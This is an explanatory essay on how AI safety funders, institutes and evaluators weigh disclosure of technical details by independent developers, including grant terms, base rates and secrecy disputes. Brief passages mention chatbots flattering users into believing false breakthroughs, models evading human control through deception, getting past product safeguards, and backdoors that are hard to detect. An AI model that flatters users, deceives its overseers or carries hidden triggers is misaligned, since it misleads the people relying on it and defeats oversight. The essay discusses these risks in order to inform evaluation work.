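# Why AI safety organisations ask independent developers for technical details, and how dangerous capabilities are disclosed

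## Who asks for technical details, and what counts as one?

AI safety is the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its organisations fund research, test AI systems and pass on warnings about them. Independent developers, who build or study AI alone or in small teams outside the large laboratories, are among those who approach these organisations for money, testing or public support. The organisation usually responds by asking how the work functions.

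Suppose a developer working alone finds a new method for training language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. She says it reaches any given test score with a tenth of the computation the standard method needs. If she is right, a training run that would cost a million dollars in rented chips would cost her a hundred thousand. She writes to a safety organisation to ask for a grant to try the method on larger models and for a public statement that the result is real. The organisation replies by asking how the method works.

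It wants technical details, meaning information that lets a competent outsider check or repeat the result. In her case, these are the procedure, the code, the training data, her test logs and the weights of the models she trained (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). The "tenth of the computing power" in her letter is not a technical detail, because it doesn't let anyone check or repeat the result.

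### Who might receive the letter

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million in five months through its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research. Typical grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, for anything from the cost of querying commercial models to founding a new research group. Cheaper training is not among the 21 research areas listed in the call, so the developer would have to explain why making AI ten times cheaper to train reduces risk. That is hard to do if she will not describe her method.

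Public institutes are government bodies that research and test AI, and some also fund outside work. The British one, the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the UK's science and technology ministry. Its largest grant programme offered up to £1 million per project, along with computing power and advice from its own researchers. The programme received more than 800 applications for 60 awards, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One of the funded projects closely resembles the running example. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the weights as the model learns. They aim to make the outcome of training more predictable, but will also examine whether a related change to the model speeds up training. The institute's announcement names the method and outlines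 how it behaves, so these applicants were not keeping the method secret.

Few of these options are open to a lone developer today. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists that programme as closed, with a similar one unlikely in 2026. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund invited researchers at academic institutions and non-profits, according to its *Grants* page, which leaves out developers working on their own. The institute's American counterpart is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. It assesses new AI systems, but a developer who wants a public verdict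 can expect little from it.

Third-party evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test AI systems that other people built and report what they find. A published finding is the closest thing on offer to the endorsement that the developer wants. But evaluators spend most of their effort on the leading companies, and even there they work under tight limits. The UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

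Some AI laboratories run their own intake programmes, which give outside researchers money or access to models. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* is one example. Unlike the other recipients, a laboratory trains models as its business, so a tenfold saving would be worth a great deal of money to it. Other recipients can also have ties to AI companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business all back the British institute's alignment programme, so a developer worried about protecting her idea has good reason to ask who reads the applications.

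A coordinator receives reports of problems and passes them to whoever needs to act, but does not fund or judge projects itself. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long done this for software flaws. A newer website, FLARE-AI, does the same for AI. Anyone can fill in a form about a flaw or incident and send the resulting report to independent coordinators, government agencies or the model's developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and Appel (2025) found in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report nothing, or tell one company but not the others affected.

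A cheaper training method fits this process badly because it is not a flaw that a vendor can patch. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a closer fit, a coordinator inside the US government that would take reports of what AI systems can do. It also asks AI companies to set up intake procedures for independent researchers who want to report such capabilities.

### The ladder of disclosure

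There are several steps between silence and handing over everything, and each proves more than the one below it but also gives more away. Charnock and colleagues drew up a similar scale for large companies that let outsiders test their models. They separate access to the model from information about it, since a company might let evaluators query a model freely while telling them little about its training data. A lone developer has simpler choices, which fit into five steps.

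The lowest level of detail is a bare claim, for example that a method achieves the same performance with a tenth of the computing power. This proves nothing and reveals little beyond the fact that somebody thinks such a saving exists. It can be enough for a first contact. Open Philanthropy began by asking for a 300-word expression of interest, and Thinking Machines asks for a one-page summary and the contributors' CVs.

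Next, the developer could send measured results: test scores for models of several sizes, the computation each run used, and curves showing how the error fell during training. An expert can then check whether the numbers are consistent and whether the saving holds as the models grow, but must still rely on the developer to report them accurately. Large companies also choose how much of their own testing to reveal. At the least detailed end, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company could disclose more by adding its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, or disclose the most by handing over its full internal reports.

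A description of the method explains what the developer changed. It lets a specialist judge whether the idea could work, and also lets them try it. How much it gives away depends on the method. If the saving comes from months of engineering, a rival who reads a two-page description still has most of the work to do. But a description of a one-line change to the optimiser reveals the whole method, and a thief would gain almost nothing more from the code.

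Supervised use lets the organisation see the system work without taking it away. Evaluators of a finished model usually send it questions and study the answers, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. That could show that this developer's model performs well, but not how much computation went into making it. To check her claim about computation, the organisation would have to supervise a training run. It would choose the data and the model size, count the computation and test the resulting model, while the code stayed on a machine that she controls.

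Supervised use can leak technical details too. Under what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, evaluators also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. A skilled evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design from those probabilities.

The full code and weights are the most detailed disclosure. With them, a competent recipient can repeat the training from scratch and examine the model's internals, and the developer has no secrets left to keep from that recipient. The nearest equivalent for a large company is white-box access, which gives evaluators the full inner workings of a model. It allows the most accurate evaluations and carries the most serious security risks. A company can reduce those risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface,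 or by inviting them on site. The developer in the example may have only a rented chip and an email account, without the servers, security staff and lawyers that a large company has.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the depth of access should depend on the stakes. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while white-box access suits a step-change in capability or a case where the decision to release depends on the test. A tenfold saving, if real, looks much more like a step-change than a minor update, so the organisation has grounds to ask the developer for a great deal of access.

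*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit for leading AI companies, based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Two reasons to refuse

A developer might decline to give more detail because someone could take the idea, or because the idea could do harm if it spread. People often give both reasons together, but the two concerns need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a buyer who offers a fair price for the method and plans to publish it the next day. A developer who fears only losing the idea would sell, while one who fears harm would refuse because publication would spread the method.

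Intellectual property law protects a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information, only while its owner keeps it secret. The owner has no claim against a rival who discovers the same thing independently. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention, generally for 20 years from filing, in return for a public description of how it works. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to pass it on or misuse it. Inventors want this promise before they show anything because a buyer has to see an idea to value it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. This problem is known as Arrow's disclosure paradox.

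An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Even pointing people towards a promising idea can be one. A dangerous capability is something an AI system or method makes possible that could cause serious harm if it were widely available. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* borrows a definition from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which gives three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for that proposal thought such definitions were too vague.

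The vagueness matters here because the list doesn't include cheaper training methods, whose danger is indirect. According to the same proposal, falling costs put models that were recently the most powerful within reach of many more people. The developer's method would cut the cost of training by 90%, so more people could afford to train a model with dangerous capabilities.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle hazardous information about software. The person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before the public hears about it. The CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT Guide to CVD* describes this as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and then disclosing both the flaw and its remedy.

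A remedy for one fear can do nothing for the other or make it worse. A patent would protect the developer against loss, but it would also make the dangerous method public. An NDA helps a little with both. It gives her someone to sue, which helps somewhat if a company steals the method but very little if the method is already widely available online.

The organisation cannot tell which fear she has. She would also write "I can't tell you how it works" if the method did not work at all.

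### A forum user with a design for AGI

Something similar happened on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in AI safety discuss their work. In *Memetic hazards of AGI architecture posts*, a user described drafting a post about a possible design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The user thought someone could build it with current technology in three to five years, or faster with serious effort, but admitted that it might well not be feasible. The user asked whether to treat the idea as a "memetic hazard", an idea that does harm by spreading, and was inclined to discuss it covertly with "the AI Safety crowd", who could judge whether it would work and get a head start on making it safe.

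The user feared harm and showed no sign of fearing theft, and money was not a factor. They had made the claim but gone no further. "The AI Safety crowd" also doesn't identify a person or organisation to whom anyone could send a document.

In the replies, one person endorsed keeping the idea from wide circulation and starting with small private discussions. Another had ideas about what current AI lacked but had decided not to share them, reasoning that a correct idea would speed up AGI and a wrong one would probably do nothing, so sharing could only do harm. This argument leaves out the benefit the original poster hoped for, which is that safety researchers might use a correct idea to prepare. However, the commenter would reconsider if some piece of safety work came to depend on the ideas.

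A blunter commenter told the poster to build the design, arguing that anyone who couldn't was probably not at the top of the field, so their design was probably wrong and therefore safe to publish. The poster answered that prototyping had already begun, and that they would probably keep the details private until some of the hypotheses had been proved. In terms of the ladder, that means getting measured results before describing the method.

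The commenter who wrote the longest reply warned that secrets do not stay secret, because somebody else has probably had the same idea and one of those people will eventually act on it. The commenter thought it was worth getting advice in the meantime, but that advisers would probably be wrong without the full information, and that each person told might do something the teller dislikes.

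## Why is a developer's word not enough?

The organisation has no reason to think the developer is lying, but sincere people are often wrong about their own discoveries, and a method that works can still do harm. The organisation also has to consider the people who will rely on its verdict, and who else will write to it if it pays for claims that nobody can check.

### Most claimed breakthroughs are wrong

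Most new scientific ideas turn out to be false, even when experienced researchers propose them. Chatbots have made the error easier to miss. Someone talks an idea through with a chatbot, the chatbot praises it and supplies equations or code, and the person comes away believing they have made a discovery. By September 2025 this had happened to enough people that a LessWrong user published a guide for them, eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). (LLM stands for large language model.)

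Typically, a chatbot told the person during a long conversation that their breakthrough was real, and the person has never published peer-reviewed work in the field. The idea often mixes several fields and comes with new terminology and words like "fractal", "quantum" and "emergent". The chatbot may have told the person that their doubts show the idea is sound. Some are puzzled that the experts they wrote to haven't replied.

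eggsyntax recommends starting with a quick check: show the idea to a different model that has no memory of earlier conversations, and don't say whose idea it is, because models tend to flatter an author. The suggested prompt asks whether the work is valid and new, and whether the mathematics contains errors. The person should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They should not take a bad review back to the first chatbot, which may explain it away.

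The next step is an experiment. The person states a specific, measurable prediction, registers it publicly with the planned analysis, and runs a test that would show if the idea were false. Only then should they ask experts for feedback, with a short write-up that links to the raw data. Even an idea that passes the test may well be wrong.

The developer in the running example makes a claim that is easier to test by experiment than most. "A tenth of the computation" is measurable, and training two models side by side could prove it false. The other checks would require her to give up some secrecy. To get a useful review from a commercial chatbot, she would have to type her method into a system that an AI company runs, and to follow the advice on approaching experts, she would have to share her data. She could avoid the chatbot problem by running a downloaded model on her own machine, though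 it might be a weaker reviewer.

Some readers thought the guide was too strict. One of them, Charlie Steiner, argued that scientists often work without a formal hypothesis or an experiment of their own. He preferred to ask whether the person knows the state of the field and has worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. But he accepted that a registered and completed experiment gets the attention of people who would otherwise scoff. eggsyntax expected readers who had been fooled by a chatbot to assume that any exception applied to them, and so kept the stricter wording.

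Another reader doubted that people doing meaningful new research could fall into this trap, arguing that language models can't produce or verify new ideas. eggsyntax thought this was overstated, because human judges in blind tests had rated some models' research ideas as highly as people's or higher. So although the typical claim is false, nobody can rule out true ones in advance.

That reply looks stronger at the end of 2026 than it did when eggsyntax wrote it. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so an organisation can't dismiss a letter just because its author worked with AI. But the same systems help people with mistaken claims produce fluent papers, working code and convincing charts. If AI leads to ten times as many of both real and false discoveries, the share that is real stays the same, but the organisation has ten times as many letters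 to read.

Several of the mathematical results also came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, so nobody had to trust the people who announced them. There is no such proof for a developer's claim about training costs, so somebody has to train the models to check it.

### How much each piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a letter like hers should move the organisation. It is simplest with odds:

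odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often real claims produce the evidence ÷ how often mistaken claims produce it)

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 claimed breakthroughs in AI training is real. Suppose also that 90% of people with a real method write a confident pitch, and that 50% of mistaken people do. An independent test then passes 95% of real methods and 1% of false ones. Out of a million claims, this many would survive each stage:

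| Evidence so far | Real methods | Mistaken claims | Chance that a claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| A confident pitch | 900 | 499,500 | 0.2% |
| The pitch and one test | 855 | 4,995 | 15% |
| The pitch and two independent tests | 812 | 50 | 94% |

The pitch multiplies the odds that a developer is right by only 1.8, because so many mistaken people are confident too. If everyone had a chatbot to write for them, the pitch would be even weaker evidence, and it would be no evidence at all once mistaken people pitched as well as those who are right.

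Passing a test multiplies the odds that a claim is real by 95. But an organisation that endorsed every method that passed one test would still be wrong about 85% of the time. The confident pitches included only 900 real methods, while 1% of the half a million mistaken claims, almost 5,000, would also pass. Passing a second test multiplies the odds by 95 again, so most of the claims that survive both tests would be real.

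This works only if the two tests can fail in different ways. If both testers compare the new method with the same badly tuned version of the standard one, an ordinary method will look like a large saving both times. If every mistaken method that passed the first test passes the second for the same reason, the second test adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 15%. A much smaller overlap still makes the second test much less useful. If a shared flaw explains just one in ten of the false passes, the chance after two tests is about 60%.

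Even when tests are available, knowing how a method works helps in designing them. A specialist who knows what the developer changed can think of ways the result might be an illusion and design a second test to catch them. If the method involves choosing the training data, for example, the specialist would check whether any of the test questions had got into it. A tester who knows nothing about the method has to guess what to look for.

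The starting figure also matters. A developer with several sound papers on training methods might start at 1%, and a confident pitch and one passed test would then raise that to 63%.

### A method that works may still do harm

Two good tests would show that the method works, and a supervised training run could provide both without the code leaving the developer's machine. A safety organisation also has to decide whether it wants the method to spread. Cheaper training would let safety researchers build more models to experiment on, but it would also let a careless company train a more powerful model sooner.

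Which effect is larger depends on how the method works. A saving that occurs only in small models would help academics and safety researchers a lot and the leading companies little, while one that increases with model size would help the largest companies most. The method might also make the model's internal workings simpler and easier to inspect, or more tangled and harder to inspect. Test scores from a few small models could be the same in all of these cases.

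The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran into this problem with its own theoretical research on making AI safe. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) illustrates it with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It doesn't make the calculation faster, so publishing it wouldn't speed up AI. Probability theory is different because the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily, even though a programmer can build a program that recognises cats in pictures without thinking much about probability.

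MIRI concluded that it should be slow to release any results because it found it very difficult to predict what kind its research would produce. It would want to publish something like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but publishing something more like probability theory might help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it.

MIRI's researchers had this difficulty even though they could read all of their own work. The developer's method is probably easier to judge, since a cheaper way to train models has more obvious uses than an abstract theory, but the organisation could learn exactly how it works and still not know whether to support it. Without a description, the organisation would have even less information.

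### An endorsement carries the organisation's name

The developer also wants the organisation to state publicly that her result is real. Most readers would assume that the organisation had checked the result. If it had only read her letter, it would be vouching for a claim with a 0.2% chance of being true, on the illustrative figures above. Investors might put money into her project, and other safety groups might change their plans because they expected training to become much cheaper.

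Even a grant can look like an endorsement. After Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000 in 2016, MIRI told its supporters that the grant was not a full endorsement and that Open Philanthropy disagreed with parts of MIRI's research approach.

Safety organisations especially need to protect their credibility because part of their job is to warn governments and companies about dangers. If one of them vouches for a tenfold saving that turns out to be a measurement error, officials have a reason to doubt its next warning, which may be correct. Turning down a real discovery is less embarrassing because few people hear about it. This probably makes organisations too cautious about unknown developers, so some real methods will go unsupported.

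Large companies face demands for evidence too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check on them, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The essay Axios was covering also recommends an international deal to slow AI development. Under Kokotajlo's rule, a company that found the developer's tenfold saving would have to reveal it, and in a race every competitor could use it immediately. An agreed slowdown would limit what they could do with it.

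### Paying for secrets that nobody can check

A developer may say that her method is too dangerous to describe, but someone with no method could say the same. If an organisation gives out grants based on that claim alone, people who have no method will hear about it and apply.

This would lower the starting figure in the calculation. If the extra applicants made real claims ten times rarer, at 1 in 10,000, a confident pitch and two passed tests would leave a 62% chance that the method is real, down from 94%. But refusing every secret pushes people with dangerous ideas to reveal them to get paid.

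In 2018, MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Danger was one reason for the policy, but MIRI also thought that its half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. Its researchers reported that they could think more freely in private, without worrying in advance about the consequences of their ideas. MIRI acknowledged that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting.

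Donors supported MIRI anyway. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,703,750, an amount a committee set by combining its members' judgments. Together with the remainder of an earlier grant, this covered roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private research that had most excited MIRI's leaders had "largely failed" by the end of that year. He was not sure whether it failed because of how MIRI carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

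This doesn't show that the grant was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails. MIRI told its donors about the failure and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter, which counts against the suspicion that it used secrecy to take their money. But outsiders could never look for the flaw in the theory. Two years earlier, MIRI had listed the loss of such feedback among the drawbacks of its policy.

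Donors were still asking for more information in 2025. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets for the last several years. The reader suggested that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could share details such as the hours spent, the type of project and whether it was still running, none of which would help anyone copy the work.

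A MIRI employee replied that the organisation didn't publish exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee added that donors who preferred to pay for a specific product should give MIRI less. Speaking personally, the employee called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee may be right, but a donor who never saw the research can't tell.

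Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, is more critical of this kind of secrecy. She argues that when researchers cite danger as a reason not to share their ideas, nobody can check the work, and to outsiders it looks as if they have nothing to share. Her reasoning resembles the base-rate calculation. Many people in AI say they have important secrets, and many of them have fairly impressive achievements, but not nearly impressive enough to make their claims believable. She concludes that, without some evidence, outsiders should put the chance that a particular researcher's secrets could produce AGI at close to zero.

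Secrecy can also stop colleagues from checking each other. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that runs workshops), Taylor recalls that she and other researchers were told not to ask what their colleagues were working on. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that a serious public conversation would make it arrive sooner. This is one person's account, and it describes the years before the 2018 policy, which MIRI said would make it easier for researchers to share ideas internally.

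One reader of Taylor's criticism asked how anyone could then get paid to work on ideas that are dangerous to spread. The reader agreed that people can lie about private insights without being held accountable, but thought that publishing ideas that might lead to a world-ending technology would also be bad. The reader proposed something like academic tenure, in which researchers first show their ability in public, as MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did with his writing on AI safety, and funders then pay for their private work based on that record. Funders would not have to trust the researchers' opinions or follow instructions that rested on hidden work.

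Taylor said she objected to people making plans around a secret without good reason to think it exists and matters, not to tenure in this case. So the two of them had similar views on funding. A funder can reasonably pay someone with a strong public record to work in private, as long as nobody treats the grant as evidence for what the researcher won't show. Taylor also pointed out that people can provide evidence for a secret without revealing it, for example with a demonstration or a review by a third party who keeps it private.

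The tenure argument doesn't help the developer in the example much if she has no public record. She could start one by publishing something harmless, perhaps a smaller improvement to training. That could take months and wouldn't prove that the tenfold saving is real, but it would give the organisation a reason to spend time testing her claim.

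## What do safety organisations ask to see, and what do they promise in return?

A public record also helps with the British AI Security Institute (AISI). In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), it warned applicants to its alignment programme that approval was less likely without evidence of "successfully delivering work in the field". The document also sets out what applicants had to hand over and what they got in return. AISI thought a similar round unlikely in 2026, so these terms are the best guide to what it would ask of the developer.

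### What the British programme asked for

AISI ran the programme in two stages. Applicants first sent an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, which included a list of publications and a rough justification of the budget. AISI's research sponsors, who advise applicants, judged the quality of the expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a sponsor for about three weeks on the method, risks and costs before submitting a full application. A separate panel reviewed the full application, and a selection board made the decision. A project had to pass on all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, capacity and "actionability" (whether the results would be of practical use).

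The developer in the running example might get through the first stage by sharing only her measured results. The second stage would be much harder, because a sponsor can't help improve a method she won't describe, and the panel would struggle to judge whether the method was feasible. If AISI rejected her at the first stage, she wouldn't find out why, since only shortlisted applicants received individual feedback.

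AISI accepted teams of one or two and had no preference for larger ones. But its rules required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with an eligible organisation, and it expected to pair most independent researchers with a host that would sign the funding agreement and receive and manage the grant. The developer would then have to trust one more organisation with her plans.

Grantees owned any intellectual property they developed with the money. In exchange, the programme received a worldwide licence to use it without paying royalties. The licence was non-exclusive, so a grantee could still sell the same rights to others. It was also sub-licensable, so the programme could let other organisations use the work. Sub-licensing could cost this developer a lot of money, because a company that can get her improvements through the programme has no reason to buy them from her.

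On a plain reading, the licence covered only what a grantee developed with the grant. A method the developer had already finished should therefore be excluded, though the licence would cover any improvements she made with AISI's money. She would need dated records made before the project began to show which was which. She would probably have to accept the wording, since AISI described the agreement as "typically not negotiable".

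AISI decided on publication case by case, depending on the project and which funder paid for it, and told applicants to check before releasing results. Developers who feared harm could ask for limits on publication, but AISI might also impose limits on those who wanted to publish, and applicants would not know the decision before applying. They could also request dedicated hardware if they needed it for security or safety, which might be more useful to someone with a hazardous method than a promise of discretion.

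### Other funders' terms

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI and biological risks, offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) typically pays from $10,000 to over $300,000, with no set maximum, for work in four areas that include computer security and neurotechnology. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* is for projects that use AI to improve security. A cheaper training method doesn't fit well in any of these programmes, but their terms differ greatly in how funders treat what applicants send them.

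| Funder | What applicants submit | Who reads it | Can other funders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | An expression of interest, then a full plan with costs | Research sponsors, an independent panel and a selection board | Yes, some members of the funding coalition may score applications themselves |
| AI Safety Fund | A timeline, the team's record, a plan for outside feedback and a protocol for sensitive findings | The fund's grant evaluators | The fund asks the applicant's permission first |
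| Foresight Institute | Project details and references, then a detailed budget and plan | In-house reviewers, then technical advisers | No stated rule |
| OpenAI | A proposal of up to 3,000 words, with methods, papers and budget | No named group of readers | No stated rule |

The AI Safety Fund required applicants to explain how they would recognise and manage an unexpected finding that posed a security risk. The fund preferred open-source results, but allowed applicants to limit access if they could justify it. A developer who feared that her results could cause harm could therefore raise that concern without looking evasive, although she would still have to describe her research.

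Foresight promises to respect confidentiality if a grantee says that parts of a project can't be made public. The promise is in its media policy, which deals with its website, newsletter and social media accounts. It would stop Foresight from announcing the developer's method, but it doesn't restrict what the technical advisers can do with a proposal they have read.

OpenAI is blunter, requiring applicants to accept that it may already have, or may later develop, ideas "similar to or identical to" their own, and that it owes them no exclusivity. The clause protects OpenAI's right to develop such ideas independently, but does not give it permission to copy an applicant's. Still, if the developer later saw her method in an OpenAI product, she would have to show that the company took it from her proposal, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

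OpenAI has a reasonable case for the clause. It received thousands of applications in earlier rounds, and some must overlap with each other or with work its own staff had already begun. Without some protection, any rejected applicant could accuse it of theft. It also tells applicants not to submit datasets containing confidential information. So the developer should send OpenAI only what she can safely let it know.

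### What evaluators need

A funder can judge a written plan, but a third-party evaluator has to run tests. Charnock and colleagues divide what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it and time. They wrote for large AI companies and based their scheme on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not measure experimentally how much each kind of access improves the results.

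Access matters because testing only the commercial product can make a model look safer than it is. The product's safeguards may block a dangerous request that the underlying model could carry out, and limits on the number of questions may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Evaluators benefit from a "helpful-only" version, which the company hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. They can also use the model's written reasoning to tell whether it couldn't do a task or declined to.

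Evaluators can detect rare behaviour more easily if they can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and one who asks 150 times still has a 5% chance. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 2% directly. Evaluators who can train the model further on their own data may also bring out abilities that questions alone would miss, which gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do.

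Evaluators use information from the developer to decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If they know the training data included material on dangerous biology, they can test the model for that knowledge. The company's own results help too, because some companies report scores only with the safeguards on, and a model may be much more dangerous once somebody gets past them. Evaluators also need to know which tools the finished product will have, since the same model can perform very differently with different software around it.

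Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get much less. In one to three weeks they can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. A longer evaluation takes up more of the company's staff time and may delay the release. The company may also keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that the version it releases isn't the one the evaluators tested.

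A company can partly make up for a short evaluation by giving more access, because evaluators who can see word probabilities need fewer samples. But some problems require a particular kind of access. For example, backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, may be very hard to detect by questioning the model, even with all the training data.

The developer's claim is about training costs, so her evaluator would need somewhat different things. The evaluator would need access to watch training runs, and information about the runs she discarded and how carefully she tuned the standard method she compared hers with. An evaluator who saw her best run out of forty without knowing about the others could mistake luck for a discovery. The evaluator would also need enough time to train models of several sizes, because the saving might shrink as models grew.

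Evaluators could leak what they learn. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. They think these measures can probably control the risk, since other industries use them routinely. But a lone developer would mostly depend on the evaluator's own habits in handling information.

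### How well can a small fund keep a secret?

In 2023 a prospective applicant asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, about its policy on hazardous information. The applicant feared that the proposal would distract large numbers of people from AI safety, and was not worried about losing credit or profit. They wanted a reader who put AI safety first and would act to prevent the distraction.

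A fund manager answered that the permanent managers were reasonably good at discretion, but some guest managers were very new. The fund had neither "processes nor software in place" that would reliably prevent a leak, whether through people talking or a technical breach. The manager suspected the fund would be a bad place to evaluate a very hazardous proposal, and thought someone at the fund might be able to suggest another reader, probably at Open Philanthropy.

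The applicant had asked about the readers' values, and the manager thought most of the fund's managers probably shared the applicant's priorities. But someone who cares a great deal about AI safety can still leak technical details by losing a laptop or mentioning an exciting proposal to a friend.

This was one manager's informal answer, and the fund may have improved its security since. But few funders are so frank about their limits. Based on the answer, a developer can ask any recipient who can open the file, where it is stored and what happens to it after a rejection. Some research groups have written rules for hazardous ideas, as the AI company Conjecture does for its own staff. In its call for proposals, the AI Safety Fund required applicants to explain how they would secure sensitive data and results, but made no commitment about how it would store their proposals.

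### When the reader has money at stake

An organisation that receives technical details in confidence can keep them secret and still use them for its own benefit. AISI's programme gave grants to universities and non-profits, but businesses might instead receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the company. If the developer had set up a company to protect her method, she might therefore be dealing with an investor.

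An investor profits if the method makes money, which usually means keeping it exclusive or selling it widely. A safety funder might prefer that nobody used it. The two could disagree about publication, and AISI warned that projects with venture capital might face additional conditions on commercial or sensitive information. The investor might also own part of a competing company. The developer should ask about that before she describes her method, because the investor can't forget it afterwards.

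AISI considered conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. To avoid "advocacy bias", it also kept the sponsor who had helped with an application off the panel that judged it. That rule didn't prevent someone who worked for an applicant's competitor from reading the application, which matters in a programme whose backers included several AI companies. The conflict-of-interest checks might have prevented this, but AISI's answers to applicants don't explain how those checks worked.

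The AI Safety Fund also gets money from AI companies. It had a conflict-of-interest policy, and it told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not rule out a proposal. The assurance about criticism should encourage a researcher who wants to expose weaknesses in a company's models, but the right to refuse permission to share her application is more useful to a developer who wants to keep a method away from those companies.

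An AI laboratory that runs a grant programme can't remove the conflict in this way, because it trains models itself. It could have a separate team read the applications and forbid that team to discuss them with the engineers. But the OpenAI form defines the recipient as the company and its employees, agents, contractors and affiliates, so it doesn't promise applicants this separation.

### A reviewer that keeps its own rules secret

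The developer can read these terms before deciding what to send, but companies outside the US government's new review of advanced AI models can't see its terms in advance. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing such models before their release. They finished it by 1 August, but the White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order had already allowed officials to classify the tests that determine which models count as "covered", and it gave that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

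Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to set out requirements for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and nondisclosure. A developer would probably want to read these terms first, but they are among the parts kept secret, so a company outside the process can't check how well the government would protect its confidential information.

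Some of the contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The developer's small models are almost certainly not covered. But if a start-up used her method to train a model that rivalled the leading ones, the start-up couldn't tell in advance whether the review applied or what it would have to reveal.

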